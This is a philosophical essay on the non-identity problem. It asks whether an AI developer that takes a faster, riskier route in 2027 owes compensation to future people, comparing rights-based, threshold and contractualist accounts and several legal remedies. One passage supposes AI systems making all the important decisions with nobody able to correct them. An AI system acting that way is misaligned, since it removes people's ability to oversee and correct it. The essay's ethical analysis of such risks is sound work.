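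Another objection is that nobody can say how large a non-comparative harm is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the questions of which conditions count as harms and what "normal" means. Harman answers that the baseline is a healthy bodily state and a normal human lifespan, regardless of what would otherwise have happened. She leaves the boundaries vague, but this matters little for scarred lungs. A doctor can say what healthy lungs would allow Mira to do, and an accountant can estimate what the difference costs her. If Mira died at eight, the harm would be the loss of the rest of a normal lifespan.

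The method is less helpful if the catastrophe leaves her uninjured but ruins her country's schools and courts, because there is no medical standard for how good institutions should be. The minimum standard that Corvino considers would cover such losses, but the size of the payment would depend on where one sets the minimum.

### A better life for whoever fills the role

Caspar Hare keeps the comparison but applies it to a role instead of a person. A hospital that wants the patient in bed 12 to be healthier can treat Mrs Khan, who is in that bed, or send her home and give the bed to someone in better health. Treating her makes her better off, while replacing her only means that bed 12 has a healthier patient. Philosophers call the first an improvement *de re*, for a particular individual, and the second *de dicto*, for whoever fits a description.

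The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that if we treat "the child produced by the couple" as a role, we can say a choice was worse for that child, even if a different child would have filled the role had the couple chosen differently. People often care about roles in this way. A transport minister planning safety rules for 2060 wants that year's passengers to be safer, whoever they turn out to be.

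If the role is "a child aged eight in 2040", somebody would have filled it on either route. On the slow route, that child would have had healthy lungs and $150,000 less. The net loss is $250,000, which is what the girl in Azerbaijan can claim on the counterfactual account. A child who escaped the catastrophe unhurt could claim nothing, because the fast route left the person in her role $150,000 richer.

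The sum owed to Mira depends on how the role is described. If the role is "the first child of Mira's mother", the child who filled it on the slow route might have had a wealthier father, and Mira's claim would grow for a reason unrelated to AI. If her mother would have had no children on the slow route, nobody would have filled the role, and there would be nothing to compare. A broad role avoids these problems but makes the comparison less about Mira.

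More basically, Parfit could find no familiar moral principle that would let us infer that the couple did wrong from the fact that their child is worse off. This inference is especially hard to justify if the child wants compensation. Similarly, if Mrs Khan's illness is incurable, she can't complain that the hospital could have given her bed to a healthier patient. That may be a reason for the hospital to choose its patients differently, but it doesn't mean the hospital took anything from her.

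An English court nevertheless ruled for a claimant in much the same position. In *Toombes v Mitchell* (2021), Evie Toombes, who has spina bifida, sued her mother's doctor, claiming that he should have advised her mother to take folic acid for several months before conceiving. Her lawyers conceded that her mother would have had a genetically different child if she had waited. The judge found that the later conception would have produced "a normal healthy child" and held the doctor liable.

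McMahan considers whether Toombes could claim a right to be as well off as that other child could reasonably have expected to be. He doesn't think this would strictly be compensation, but he sees a case for it. Suppose another doctor gives equally careless advice just after conception, when folic acid would still have prevented the condition in the same child. That child has an ordinary claim to damages. It would seem arbitrary to give that child millions of pounds and Toombes nothing because the mistake in her case came a few weeks earlier. Parfit held that it makes no moral difference whether such an effect is worse for the person who suffers it, which he called the No-Difference View.

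McMahan rejects the view as a general rule. Killing a healthy 60-year-old who would have lived happily to 80 seems much worse than creating someone who will live to 60 instead of someone else who would have lived to 80. He also imagines a woman who, on a whim, chooses an ugly man as her child's father when better-looking friends were equally willing. Her child will be at some disadvantage because of his looks, but it is hard to believe she owes him damages. If she had disfigured an existing child, that child would have a much stronger claim.

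Late in the draft, McMahan considers a more limited position. If a choice causes suffering, the victim's claim may be as strong as anyone else's, even if the victim would not otherwise have existed. If the choice only limits the good things in the victim's life, the claim is weaker. On this view, Mira's claim for the pain in her lungs would be as strong as the Azerbaijani girl's, but her claim for lost earnings would not. If death counts as the loss of further good life rather than as suffering, a catastrophe that killed Mira instantly and painlessly might give her less of a complaint than one that left her ill for years.

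### Accepting that nobody was wronged

Boonin keeps the counterfactual account and accepts what follows from it. On this account, the baseline for Mira is what would have happened to her on the slow route. She would not have existed, so the developer owes her nothing for the 0.8 points, however badly the catastrophe injures her. Boonin limits this conclusion to people whose lives are no worse than never having lived.

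Boonin tries to explain why the conclusion seems so hard to accept. In ordinary cases, a decision that leads to people living badly has usually made them worse off. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks we find it hard to keep in mind that non-identity cases are different, so we react to them as if they were ordinary. On his view, once we notice this mistake, we should be more willing to give up the belief that anyone did wrong.

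The entry replies that philosophers have been well aware of the distinction since Parfit and still think Depletion is wrong. Boonin's reasoning is even harder to accept in some other cases. Kavka imagines a couple who sign a contract to conceive a child and hand it over at birth as a slave in return for $50,000. The child suffers, but its life is worth living, and it would not have existed without the contract. If the couple harm nobody else, Boonin's reasoning implies that they do nothing wrong.

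If a choice cannot harm someone who would not otherwise have existed, a decision about AI becomes harder to criticise the more it disrupts people's lives. If the release of a dangerous system changed very few lives before it injured anyone, many of the victims would have existed anyway and could complain. It seems odd that a developer should owe less for causing more upheaval.

However, someone who thinks the developer owes Mira nothing doesn't have to conclude, as Boonin does, that nothing wrong was done because no one was harmed. On Parfit's view, Mira also has no loss for the developer to repair, but Depletion and the slave contract are still wrong. Some philosophers also think a choice can wrong a person without harming her, in which case Mira might have a claim that doesn't depend on a loss.

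### Harm in court

In 2018 a federal court in California considered what it takes to connect a company's conduct to harm. Oakland and San Francisco had sued BP, Chevron, ConocoPhillips, Exxon and Royal Dutch Shell, which together account for over 11% of the carbon dioxide and methane pollution accumulated since the Industrial Revolution. The cities wanted them to pay for sea walls and other protection because the companies had kept marketing fossil fuels long after learning about the dangers.

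Nedevska (2019) recounts in *The non-identity problem in climate ethics* that Judge William Alsup dismissed the case. The court could hear a claim against a company based outside California only if the company's activities in the state were linked to the harm. Alsup reasoned that global warming would have continued without any of those activities. The cities had not claimed that the sea would not have risen if any one company had produced less, so they could not show that the companies' conduct was a "but for" cause of the harm.

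Nedevska says that Oakland's case against BP was not a non-identity case, because the people of Oakland would have existed whatever BP did. Their difficulty was that too many others had contributed to the warming. But she argues that the ruling shows that a philosophical problem about harm can decide what happens in court. If the claimants were people in the distant future, their claim could fail the but-for test because they would not have existed without the emissions. That might affect both which court heard the case and what it decided. She adapts Boonin's five premises to high emissions and concludes that a judge who accepted all of them could not find that a defendant had wronged distant generations.

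Mira could face both difficulties. The developer might argue that if it had taken the slow route in 2027, its rival would have taken the fast one, so the danger would have come anyway. It might add that Mira would not have existed in that case. Under the but-for test, either argument would defeat her claim if the facts supported it.

But a judge need not apply the test to the claimant as an individual. In *Toombes*, the judge compared the claimant with a healthy child who would have been somebody else, and held the doctor liable. Most courts that have heard such claims have rejected them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, because negligence law requires that the defendant made the claimant worse off. McMahan objects that the *Toombes* judgment never explains how the doctor's failure to bring about a different, healthier child could entitle Toombes herself to damages.

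## Do future people have rights to a minimum that AI development can violate?

One possible answer to McMahan is that the doctor violated Toombes's rights. The philosopher James Woodward argued in 1986 that an act can violate someone's rights even if it leaves him better off overall. In one of his cases, an airline refuses to sell a ticket to Smith because he is black, and the plane then crashes and kills everyone on board. The refusal saved Smith's life, but it was still unfair and demeaning, and he can complain about it.

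McMahan's taxi passenger had a broken arm, but Smith has no injury, so it is hard to say what the airline should pay him. Magnusson (2018), in *Children’s rights and the non-identity problem*, gives an example in which the amount owed is easier to work out. A factory pays poor people an unfairly low wage for dangerous work, and they accept because there are no better jobs nearby. Suppose they would earn $3 a day without the factory, it pays them $6, and a fair wage would be $10. The factory has made them $3 a day better off, but it still owes them $4 a day.

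If Mira has a right to some minimum, the developer might likewise owe her the difference. But the factory could have paid its workers $10, while the slow route could not have given Mira a safer life. Parfit raises this difficulty about a child whose parents could not have had that child in better conditions. Woodward compares having such a child to making a promise you know you can't keep. If Anna sells the same bicycle to two people, she can't excuse herself by saying she couldn't deliver it to both.

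The developer's position is slightly better than Anna's. Money cannot cure a genetic disorder, but even after Mira is born it can buy some of what she lacks, such as food, housing and treatment.

### Rights that nobody holds yet

Mira does not yet exist in 2027, and some philosophers conclude that rights cannot protect people like her from decisions made that year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* replies that future people will have rights when they exist, and that our present actions can violate those rights. In Joel Feinberg's version of Parfit's broken glass example, a man hides a bomb in a kindergarten with a timer set for six years. He has a duty not to plant it because the five-year-olds it will kill, though not yet born, will have rights.

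The bomb, however, does not affect which children are born. David Heyd objects that rights belong to identifiable people, so a choice that decides who will exist cannot be limited by the rights of the people it creates. Magnusson, following Rahul Kumar, answers that Smith had his right as a citizen equal to others, not because of his birth date or his parents, and that the airline would have wronged any other black customer in the same way. Similarly, the developer does not need to know that Mira in particular will be born. It knows that there will probably be children in 2040 and that they will need food, shelter and care.

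A person is entitled to the minimum if she comes into existence, but this does not give Mira a right to exist. A restaurant owner must serve safe food to whoever comes in, but he does not wrong anyone by closing for the day. The slow route would therefore not have violated any of Mira's rights, even though she would never have been born.

Whether future people have rights also depends on what rights are for. On the will theory, a person has a right only if she can exercise it, by demanding what she is owed or waiving it. Mira could do this once she grew up, provided the developer still existed. Someone conceived in 2150 could not demand anything from the people who made the choice in 2027, so on this theory she would have no rights against them. On the interest theory, a right protects an important interest of its holder, whether or not she can enforce it. This theory more easily explains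 why babies have rights, and it puts no time limit on the developer's duties.

### Meyer's threshold and the idea of enough

A right to a minimum also needs an account of what it means to violate it. The philosopher Lukas Meyer proposes a threshold notion of harm, on which an act can harm a person by leaving her below a level that she ought to reach. Applied to Mira, it requires all of the following:

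- The fast route brings her into existence below the minimum, or puts her below it once she exists.
- She would not be in that state if the developer had not acted in a way that affected her at all.
- If the developer could not avoid leaving people below the minimum, it failed to keep the harm as small as possible.

Mira can meet the second condition even though she would not have existed on the slow route, because someone who never exists is not below any minimum. The last condition protects a developer that had only bad options and chose the least harmful one.

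Meyer's view resembles the non-comparative accounts of Shiffrin and Harman, but its baseline is a person's entitlements under justice rather than a healthy body. Mira's complaint is that she is worse off than she ought to be, rather than worse off than she would have been.

One way to set the level is sufficientarianism, the view that justice requires enough for everyone. Its supporters hold that we have strong reasons to bring people up to a certain level, and that these reasons weaken or disappear once people reach it. *Threshold Conceptions of Harm and Non-Identity* also builds Meyer's notion into a sufficientarian proposal.

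The encyclopedia favors a minimum over two other standards. If later people were entitled to exactly what we have, their becoming richer than us would be bad in some respect. If we had to give priority to whoever was worst off, without any upper limit, we might have to make large sacrifices to give tiny benefits to a huge number of future people. A minimum requires less. Critics such as Richard Arneson object that any line is arbitrary, and it does seem strange for someone just below it to have a powerful claim while someone just above it has none. The objection is less serious if claims above the line still count, but for less.

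Basic needs are a fairly stable way to define the minimum. We don't know what people will want in 2150, but we know they will become ill without food. Magnusson's minimum for children includes adequate health, nutrition, shelter, parental care and protection from abuse. Boonin suspects that philosophers have invented such a right only to solve the non-identity problem. Magnusson replies that children who already exist have rights to these things, so it is natural to think future children will too.

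Christoph Herrler sets a similar minimum for climate change in the Intergenerational Justice Review's *Existential and unknown risks for future generations (II)* (2022). He argues that all present and future people have a human right to basic goods such as food, water and a safe place to live. As the journal's editorial puts it, we must ensure that future generations can exercise their human rights as fully as possible.

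However, falling below a minimum cannot be the only way to be harmed. Someone who steals a convertible from a man with a mansion and a penthouse harms him, even though he still has far more than enough. Meyer therefore counts an act as harmful if it either leaves someone below the minimum or makes an existing person worse off than she would otherwise have been. The girl in Azerbaijan might be able to complain on both grounds, and Mira only on the first.

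### Would Mira waive the right?

Parfit doubts that appeals to rights can solve the problem. He cites a letter to *The Times* from a man whose mother was 14 when she had him. Despite a difficult upbringing, the man enjoyed his life and objected to the suggestion that it would have been better if he had never been born. Parfit thinks that if the man's mother violated one of his rights, he might waive it. Mira might do the same if she is glad to be alive.

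The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares having a child who is born below the minimum with performing urgent heart surgery on an unconscious patient. The surgeon operates without permission but does nothing wrong, because the patient would surely agree. Boonin argues that the child would also have agreed if anyone could have asked her, or will agree later.

Magnusson rejects both versions of this argument. The patient already exists when the surgeon operates, and he will die if she doesn't. Mira doesn't exist in 2027, so she can't agree to the fast route, and the developer would deprive her of nothing by refusing to take it. Even if we imagine asking her, Magnusson thinks that choosing between a life below the minimum and no life at all would be like choosing between your money and your life when a robber demands one.

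His comparison with the robber is less convincing. The robber could let his victim keep both, but the developer could not offer Mira the safety of the slow route. In that respect her choice is more like the patient's, and we do not usually consider a patient's consent worthless just because the alternative is death.

His reply about later consent is stronger. Suppose the patient wakes up and objects because his religion forbids surgery. If the surgeon had no reason to expect this, she still acted permissibly. But if the patient's later refusal cannot make the operation wrong, it is hard to see how his later approval could have made it right. Whether the surgeon acted permissibly depends on what she could reasonably assume when she operated. Similarly, a waiver from Mira in 2050 might end her claim, but it would not have given the developer permission in 2027.

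Being glad about the result of an act is different from agreeing to the act. David Velleman writes that a child who is glad to be born has not thereby waived "his birthright". He points out that a reason not to end a life may not be a good enough reason to start one. Similarly, a woman who meets her husband in hospital after a careless driver hits her might be glad, on the whole, that the accident happened, but she can still claim compensation from the driver.

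Mira can also argue that although her existence depended on the fast route, it does not depend on whether the developer pays her in 2050. If we infer a waiver from her interest in being alive, it should cover no more than that interest requires. The developer might answer that it would have taken the slow route if it had expected to pay everyone, so Mira should have been willing to give up the money as well. That might have been a good bargain for her if someone could have offered it in 2027, but by 2050 she already exists and gains nothing by giving up the money.

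Another objection is that such a right seems to make too many people wrongdoers. If every child has a right not to be born into slavery, an enslaved couple with no hope of escape would seem to do wrong by having a child. Hallie Liberto avoids this by making the wrong depend on whether someone has exploited the child. The couple in Kavka's slave contract, who are paid to have a child who will be enslaved, clearly exploit the child, while the enslaved couple do not. A developer that takes profits early and leaves the danger to later people looks more like the couple who took the money.

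### Paying the shortfall

If Mira has a threshold right, meaning a right not to fall below a stated minimum, compensation can be the amount needed to bring her up to that minimum. Suppose the minimum is $12,000 a year over a 75-year life, or $900,000 in all, and Mira has $700,000 over her lifetime after both the injury to her lungs and her gain from AI's early arrival. The developer then owes her the $200,000 shortfall, compared with $400,000 on Shiffrin's account and nothing on the counterfactual account.

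The same injury can produce very different shortfalls. The table adds a classmate who has rich parents and was conceived in the same month as Mira, and it gives the girl in Azerbaijan a younger sister, also conceived in 2031.

| Person | Lifetime resources after the injury | Shortfall from $900,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Mira | $700,000 | $200,000 |
| Mira's classmate | $1,750,000 | None |
| Girl in Azerbaijan | $400,000 | $500,000 |
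| Her younger sister | $400,000 | $500,000 |

The classmate receives nothing, although her lungs are as badly scarred as Mira's. This is a problem with measuring the minimum in money, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls an unreliable guide to how well people live. If adequate health is part of the minimum, the developer must pay for her treatment however rich her parents are, but need not replace her lost earnings.

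The girl in Azerbaijan has the opposite difficulty, because the $250,000 loss that the developer caused her is only half of her shortfall. The other half comes from the poverty of her village, since she would have had just $650,000 even on the slow route. A sufficientarian would say that someone should make up that half, but the payment would not be compensation for what the developer did.

Her younger sister would not have existed on the slow route, so there is no shortfall on that route to subtract from hers. Meyer's conditions, read literally, might make the developer responsible for her full $500,000 shortfall, because its choice brought her into existence that far below the minimum. The developer would then owe her twice as much as her older sister for the same injury.

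Matthew Hanser's work suggests a solution. He argues that a choice must cause the hardship itself, not merely the existence of the person who suffers it. The developer caused the injury but not the village's poverty, so it should pay each sister $250,000. But to calculate that figure for the younger sister, we have to ask what a girl in her place would have had on the slow route. This again requires Hare's comparison between people who fill the same role, but only to decide how much of the shortfall the developer caused, since she has a claim in the first place because of her right to the minimum.

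### Three outcomes for AI

If AI goes well, few people may have such a claim. Bostrom and colleagues' basic income of $40,000 a year is more than three times the minimum used here. Suppose everyone receives it except ten million people in countries the scheme does not reach, who are each $2,000 a year short of the minimum. Making up the shortfall would cost $20 billion a year, while the basic income would cost $320 trillion a year for eight billion people. The developer would owe nothing to those who already had enough, however large its profits. If they have a claim to more, it must come from a principle for sharing wealth above the minimum.

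If AI left a billion later people each $4,000 a year short of the minimum, making up the shortfall would take $4 trillion a year. A catastrophe that large would probably also bankrupt the developer, if the developer still existed. Bostrom and colleagues' Risk Compensation Principle gives special weight to cases like this, where payment after the event would fail. Unless someone sets money aside beforehand, the people who most need the right to a minimum may therefore benefit least from it.

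People might also have plenty of money but no influence over how they live. A few companies or AI systems might make all the important decisions, with nobody else able to correct them. These people would meet a minimum limited to food, shelter and health, but they would fall below the one John Rawls proposes for later generations, which is the conditions needed to establish and preserve just institutions. It is hard to say how much money would make up for the loss of such institutions, so the shortfall can no longer be stated as a clear sum.

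The strangest result of this view is that a developer would owe more to future people if it left them slightly poor than if it prevented them all from existing. If everyone dies in 2040, the catastrophe kills Mira while she is at primary school and violates her right to a decent life. But the child whom her neighbours would have conceived in 2045 never exists, and so never has any rights.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that rights to a minimum may give us no reason to prefer a future in which everyone lives well above that minimum to one with no people. It concludes that rights cannot account for all our concern about the future. Someone who accepts a right to a minimum can still say that extinction would be terrible for the people it killed, and that there are other reasons for humanity to continue. None of these reasons gives people who are never conceived a claim to compensation.

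### Security as part of the minimum

If people are entitled to security as well as resources, AI development can violate future people's rights even in the good outcome. A family with a comfortable house and plenty to eat still lacks something basic if the house stands below a cracked dam. Catriona McKinnon argues that creating or speeding up a possible cause of extinction undermines human security even if extinction never happens. On her account, security is a good that extends over time, and people need it to live lives of value.

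In the Intergenerational Justice Review, Herrler's minimum includes a safe place to live, and Dominik Koesling and Claudia Bozzaro argue that losing effective antibiotics would unjustly make future people vulnerable again to diseases that doctors can now treat. If these views are right, a continuing serious risk from AI might leave everyone below the minimum, even in a rich world.

There are good reasons to include security in the minimum, since more income does not always make up for its absence. But nobody can be completely safe, so a minimum that allowed no risk would put everyone below it. Suppose the limit is a 1% lifetime risk of dying in an AI catastrophe, and Mira's risk is 2%. At $1,000 per percentage point, her shortfall would be worth $1,000, half of the $2,000 she could claim if all her risk counted. The fast route accounts for 40% of the risk, so its share of the shortfall would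 be $400.

Whether the developer owes Mira compensation then depends on a limit that is hard to justify and a risk that is hard to measure. The journal's editorial compares climate change to a ship sailing towards a cliff in fog. We know what a collision would do, but not how far away the cliff is. It compares AI to a voyage into the Bermuda Triangle, where other ships have vanished and nobody knows why. Herrler can point to the food and water that people will need on a hotter planet. It is much harder to say whether Mira's risk is 2% or 0.5%. If it is 0.5%, the risk is within the limit and the developer owes her nothing for it.

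Whether someone falls below the minimum also depends on how long the danger lasts. If it ended in 2040, Mira would have spent her childhood without adequate security, even if she grew up rich and unharmed. A girl conceived in 2060 would have been safe all her life and would have no claim on this ground. If the danger continued into her lifetime, she too would fall below the minimum, however high her income.

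## Can future people be wronged without being harmed?

Whether Mira falls below a minimum depends on how her life turns out, but the airline wronged Smith at the ticket desk, before anyone knew that the plane would crash. Contractualism, which the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), explains complaints like Smith's. On this theory, an act is wrong if it breaks the principles for living together that nobody could reasonably reject. Someone who treats you in a way that these principles forbid wrongs you, even if she leaves you no worse off, because she has ignored your standing as a person to whom she owes a justification.

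Contractualism tests a principle by comparing the strongest objection any one person could make to it with the strongest objections to the alternatives. Consider a principle that lets developers take a fast and dangerous route to advanced AI whenever this brings earlier profits. Someone who will live with the danger can object that she might die young. If a principle forbade the fast route, the developer could object to waiting for its profits, and a customer could object to waiting for a better product. These objections are weaker, and a million customers can't combine theirs to outweigh hers, because each person can object only on his or her own behalf. A patient who will die unless AI soon produces a new medicine has a much stronger objection, so contractualism doesn't rule out every fast route. But suppose that the developer in 2027 only wanted its profits sooner.

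### Kumar's argument from standpoints

Mira seems to have weak grounds to object, since she would not have existed if the developer had followed the stricter principle. Kumar (2018) argues in *Risking Future Generations* that the developer can still wrong people like her.

Kumar begins with an ordinary case in which you are teaching your child to ride a bicycle when a driver speeds down the street and misses you both. Nothing bad has happened, but he thinks the driver has wronged you because she exposed you to danger without good reason. If she had hit you, she would have broken the same principle, with a worse result.

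The driver also did not need to know who you were. If people had to find out the preferences and psychology of everyone they might affect, they could hardly do anything. Scanlon therefore tests principles from standpoints, each of which describes a person's circumstances and the reasons people in those circumstances typically have. Pedestrians typically want to avoid injury, and anyone on the pavement occupies the pedestrian's standpoint and has the protection that goes with it.

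On Kumar's view, the fast route put Mira at risk even though she would not have existed otherwise, because risk depends on what people know and on the group they are considering. A man's risk of going bald before fifty, for example, is the share of men like him who do. Kumar also imagines a couple whose doctor tells them to take a drug for six months before conceiving, to avoid a mutation linked to severe birth defects. They ignore the advice and have a healthy child without the mutation. They were lucky, but on the evidence they had, they still put their child at risk. Similarly, the developer knows in 2027 that the fast route gives the children of 2040 an extra 0.8% chance of dying in a catastrophe.

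From the standpoint of a child living in 2040, there is a strong objection to the fast route, and the developer has only a weak reason for taking it. Once Mira exists, she occupies that standpoint, so the developer has wronged her in particular. If nobody had been born after 2027, Kumar would say that the developer had acted wrongly but had not wronged any future child. The standpoint he describes includes an interest in safety and health, but not in being born.

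Kumar applies this argument to Parfit's Risky Policy, in which an earthquake causes a catastrophe by releasing radiation from buried nuclear waste. He thinks the community wronged later people by accepting this danger to them for the sake of a slightly better life for itself and its immediate descendants. Even if the earthquake never happened, later people would have the same complaint as the parent and child whom the driver missed.

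Kumar thinks it matters whether the community wrongs these people or merely does something wrong, because we usually give duties owed to particular people priority over other reasons. Suppose that cutting emissions would put some workers out of a job. If we owed duties to the workers but had only an impersonal duty to protect the future, we might conclude that the jobs should come first. Kumar thinks that conclusion is wrong, and he avoids it by giving future people the same kind of claim as the workers.

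Kumar accepts that people who exist because of the Risky Policy can't wholly regret it, since they don't regret being alive, but he argues that they can still blame the community. To judge whether it treated them properly, they must consider how it could have expected its choice to affect whoever lived later. Mira can likewise blame the developer for showing too little concern for the children of 2040. Kumar admits that such blame is less personal than usual, because the developer had no attitude towards her as an individual.

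### Does Mira herself have a reason to object?

Kumar argues that if an act is wrong from a general standpoint, it wrongs the person who occupies that standpoint. In *Contractualism, person-affecting wrongness and the non-identity problem*, Katz accepts that an act can be wrong from a general standpoint but doubts that it therefore wrongs the person who occupies it. He uses Boonin's example of Wilma, who could take a pill for two months before conceiving but finds this inconvenient. She conceives right away and has a blind daughter, Pebbles, who is happy to be alive. If Wilma had waited, she would have had a sighted son instead.

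Katz agrees that Wilma broke a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. But if contractualism is about relationships between actual people, she wrongs Pebbles only if she can't justify her act to Pebbles herself. He compares her with Abraham, who drives home drunk on an otherwise empty road and narrowly misses Bill. Abraham has wronged Bill, but if Bill had stayed at home, Abraham would have acted wrongly without wronging him. Like Bill in the second case, Pebbles was not there when Wilma acted, and she came to exist only because of what Wilma did.

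Wilma can also offer Pebbles a justification that Abraham can't offer Bill. Without Wilma's decision, Pebbles would never have heard any music or fallen in love. Pebbles might count these as benefits. Even if existence can't benefit anyone, she has reason to be glad of her life and her relationship with her mother, and therefore of the decision that made them possible. Katz compares her with an unconscious patient in life-saving surgery, who has reasons to object but a stronger reason to accept what the surgeon did. He claims only that Pebbles could reasonably accept her mother's decision, not that she must. He concludes that contractualism leaves it unclear whether Wilma wronged her.

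The comparison with the surgeon has a weakness, because she cut the patient to save him, whereas the developer did not take the fast route in order to create Mira. Finneron-Burns (2015), in *What We Owe to Future People*, uses this point to defend Kumar. On her view, contractualism also concerns people's reasons for acting. Someone who walks past an injured stranger out of laziness wrongs him because laziness can't justify leaving him there. Similarly, a community that uses up resources for its own gain can't later justify this by pointing to people it never intended to create. The developer acted for its own profit, which can't justify to the children the danger it put them in.

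Finneron-Burns also argues that existence should not count when we test a principle. Existing is what allows a person to have interests, so it is not one of those interests, and nobody occupies the standpoint of never having existed. Counting existence would also make every principle unacceptable, even those about everyday acts. For example, people would conceive different children under a principle that allowed walks than under one that forbade them, so the children never born under either principle could object to it.

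Finneron-Burns adds that even if existence did benefit people, they could still reject the principle that brought them into existence. A slave owner benefits from slavery but could reasonably reject a principle allowing it, because it is unfair. *Contractualism and the Non-Identity Problem* (Finneron-Burns 2016) argues that the possibility of reasonable objection is enough, and that we need not know how someone would weigh her existence against her burdens. Katz replies that a reason to object, which the surgeon's patient also has, doesn't settle the matter if there are better reasons not to object.

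He also asks why Pebbles should blame her mother for her blindness without crediting her for the music, when both depend on her having been born. In Mira's case, a possible answer is that the developer caused her to hear music only by causing her to exist, but caused the danger by building dangerous machines. Those machines threaten her in the same way as they threaten the girl in Azerbaijan. This is Hanser's distinction between causing a hardship and merely causing the existence of the person who suffers it. The answer works less well for Pebbles, because her blindness and her existence began with the same conception.

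### Martin's objection to types of persons

Martin (2024), in *Navigating Nonidentity*, argues that Kumar's appeal to types of persons has two possible meanings, neither of which fits Scanlon's theory. It could mean that the reasons belong to a type, such as "future person", rather than to anyone in particular. But a reason is always a reason for somebody. We can work out what employers and employees owe each other by thinking about their roles, but if we learn that a particular employee has quite different reasons, we should consider hers, because we owe respect to her rather than to a description of her.

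Alternatively, the reasons might belong to Mira but concern how the fast route affects people of her type. She would object that children in 2040 are worse off than children in 2040 would otherwise have been. Martin replies that this is not an objection on Mira's own behalf, since she is not worse off herself. In Martin's example, a health service must choose between two treatments for a painful disease. Treatment A works better but costs more, and the two treatments suit different patients. A patient whom only B can help would get nothing from A. If we consider her only as a "future patient", we overlook this fact, which matters most to her, because everyone of that general type seems to have reason to prefer A.

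Martin agrees that when nobody yet knows which treatment will suit a patient, we should consider how a patient who might receive either would fare. But she thinks future people are different, because no particular person might live in either the depleted world or the conserved one. This is convincing about people born centuries from now, but less so about a child conceived in 2028. Nobody can tell whether her parents would also have conceived her on the slow route, so for all the developer knows, she could exist on either route. Martin's objection still applies to Mira, since we have assumed that she exists only because of the fast route.

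Martin's objection applies only to comparative reasons, and she says that non-comparative ones deserve a separate discussion. Kumar (2018) writes that people's reasons for objecting are non-comparative. Mira can object that she lives with a serious danger of early death, which is true of her as an individual, without claiming that children like her would have been safer on the slow route. The comparison comes later, when we ask whether another principle would have placed as heavy a burden on anyone. This version of the argument avoids Martin's objection, but it needs something like Shiffrin's or Harman's idea that a condition can be bad for a person whatever the alternative was.

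### Paying for a wrong that caused no loss

If Kumar is right that the developer wronged Mira, and the counterfactual account is right that she lost nothing, it is unclear whether the developer owes her money. Kumar says that harm has no bearing on whether someone was wronged but "may be relevant" to what the wrongdoer owes her, and does not develop the point. Katz warns that contractualism provides at best an "unstable grounding" for duties to compensate people in Mira's position.

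A person can certainly be wronged without suffering a loss, as Mira is, or suffer a loss without being wronged. In another of Katz's examples, Clara harmlessly picks the lock of Esau's house while he is away and takes some medicine that will save her wife's life. Katz thinks she may not have wronged Esau, because he could not reasonably object. Yet most people would expect her to replace the medicine he lost.

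The reckless driver case suggests that Mira should not expect much. The driver owes the parent and child an apology, and she owes it to them and everyone else to slow down. Any fine she pays goes to the state. On Kumar's view, the driver's offence is her disregard for other people, so the most natural remedy is for her to admit it and change. Similarly, the developer could publicly admit that it had no good reason to take the fast route, tell people what dangers remain and spend money on removing them. If that spending halved the danger left over from the fast route, Mira's risk would fall by 0.4 percentage points.

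We might also have a duty to help future people in need. Cormack (2019), in *Contractualism and Intergenerational Justice*, argues that because we can wrong future generations without harming them, we have humanitarian obligations towards them. But a humanitarian obligation would not explain why Mira should receive more than someone equally poor whom the developer never endangered.

Courts sometimes award money to claimants who have lost nothing. Nominal damages are a token sum, such as $1, that recognizes the violation of a right. In the American case *Jacque v. Steenberg Homes* (1997), a company hauled a mobile home across an elderly couple's field after they had refused permission, but did not damage the land. The jury awarded the couple $1 in nominal damages and $100,000 in punitive damages. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the punitive award because $1 alone would not deter trespassers.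 Punitive damages depend on the defendant's conduct rather than the claimant's loss.

Nominal damages would suit Mira's complaint well, since a court can use them to acknowledge that she was wronged without finding that she is worse off. But they could be a large expense for the developer. If the developer endangered ten billion people, counting those alive in 2027 and those born before the danger ended in 2040, paying each of them $1 would cost $10 billion, and delivering the money might cost even more than that. A court could acknowledge the wrong in much the same way, without requiring these payments, by formally declaring that the developer had wronged them.

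Courts can also charge a trespasser a reasonable fee for what he used. Lord Halsbury, a British judge, gave the example in 1900 of a man who takes a chair from someone's room and keeps it for a year. The man can't reduce the damages by showing that the owner rarely sat in it. The fee depends on what it would have cost to hire the chair, whether or not the owner missed it.

To apply this to Mira, we would ask what she would have charged in 2027 for permission to expose her to the extra 0.8 points of risk. If we ask about her in particular, the answer might be nothing, since she would never have been born if she had refused. If we ask from the standpoint of a child living in 2040, as Kumar would, we leave her existence out of the bargain, and the fee would be $800 at $1,000 per percentage point. But this treats her safety like a chair that the developer could have rented, and some people would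 refuse to sell permission to endanger a child at any price.

### Giving up the profits

A third remedy requires the wrongdoer to give up what he gained. Early in the twentieth century, a Kentucky landowner named Edwards ran tours of the Great Onyx Cave, whose only entrance was on his land. About a third of the cave lay under the land of his neighbour, Lee. The tours did no damage, and Lee could not have used his part of the cave because he had no way into it. In 1936 Kentucky's highest court still awarded Lee's estate a share of the net profits in proportion to his part of the cave.

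This remedy avoids the non-identity problem in setting the sum because it compares the developer's profits on the two routes, and the developer would have existed on both. We therefore don't need to know how Mira would have fared on the slow route. Suppose the developer makes $900 billion on the fast route and would have made $500 billion on the slow one. The choice earned it an extra $400 billion, or $40 for each of the ten billion people it endangered. If the extra profit were $40 trillion, each person would receive $4,000.

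| Remedy | What sets the amount | Mira's payment if the extra profit is $400 billion | If it is $40 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal damages | The wrong alone | $1 | $1 |
| Reasonable fee | The price of accepting the risk | $800 | $800 |
| Surrender of gains | The developer's extra profit | $40 | $4,000 |

Making the developer surrender its gains comes closest to the idea that people whom AI endangers should share in the profits if things go well. It also weakens the excuse that a rival would have taken the fast route if the developer had taken the slow one, because the developer would then probably have lost the race. If it would have made only $100 billion as the loser, its extra profit was $800 billion, and it would have to give up twice as much.

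However, the cave case differs from Mira's because Edwards made money by showing visitors something that belonged to Lee. The developer used nothing of Mira's, and she did not exist when it made its choice. Courts order the surrender of gains mainly where someone has exploited another person's property or confidential information, or has abused a position of trust. They don't usually order it for mere carelessness. If a delivery driver earns a £50 bonus by speeding, perhaps he should lose it, but it doesn't follow that he should give it to the pedestrians he endangered but didn't hit.

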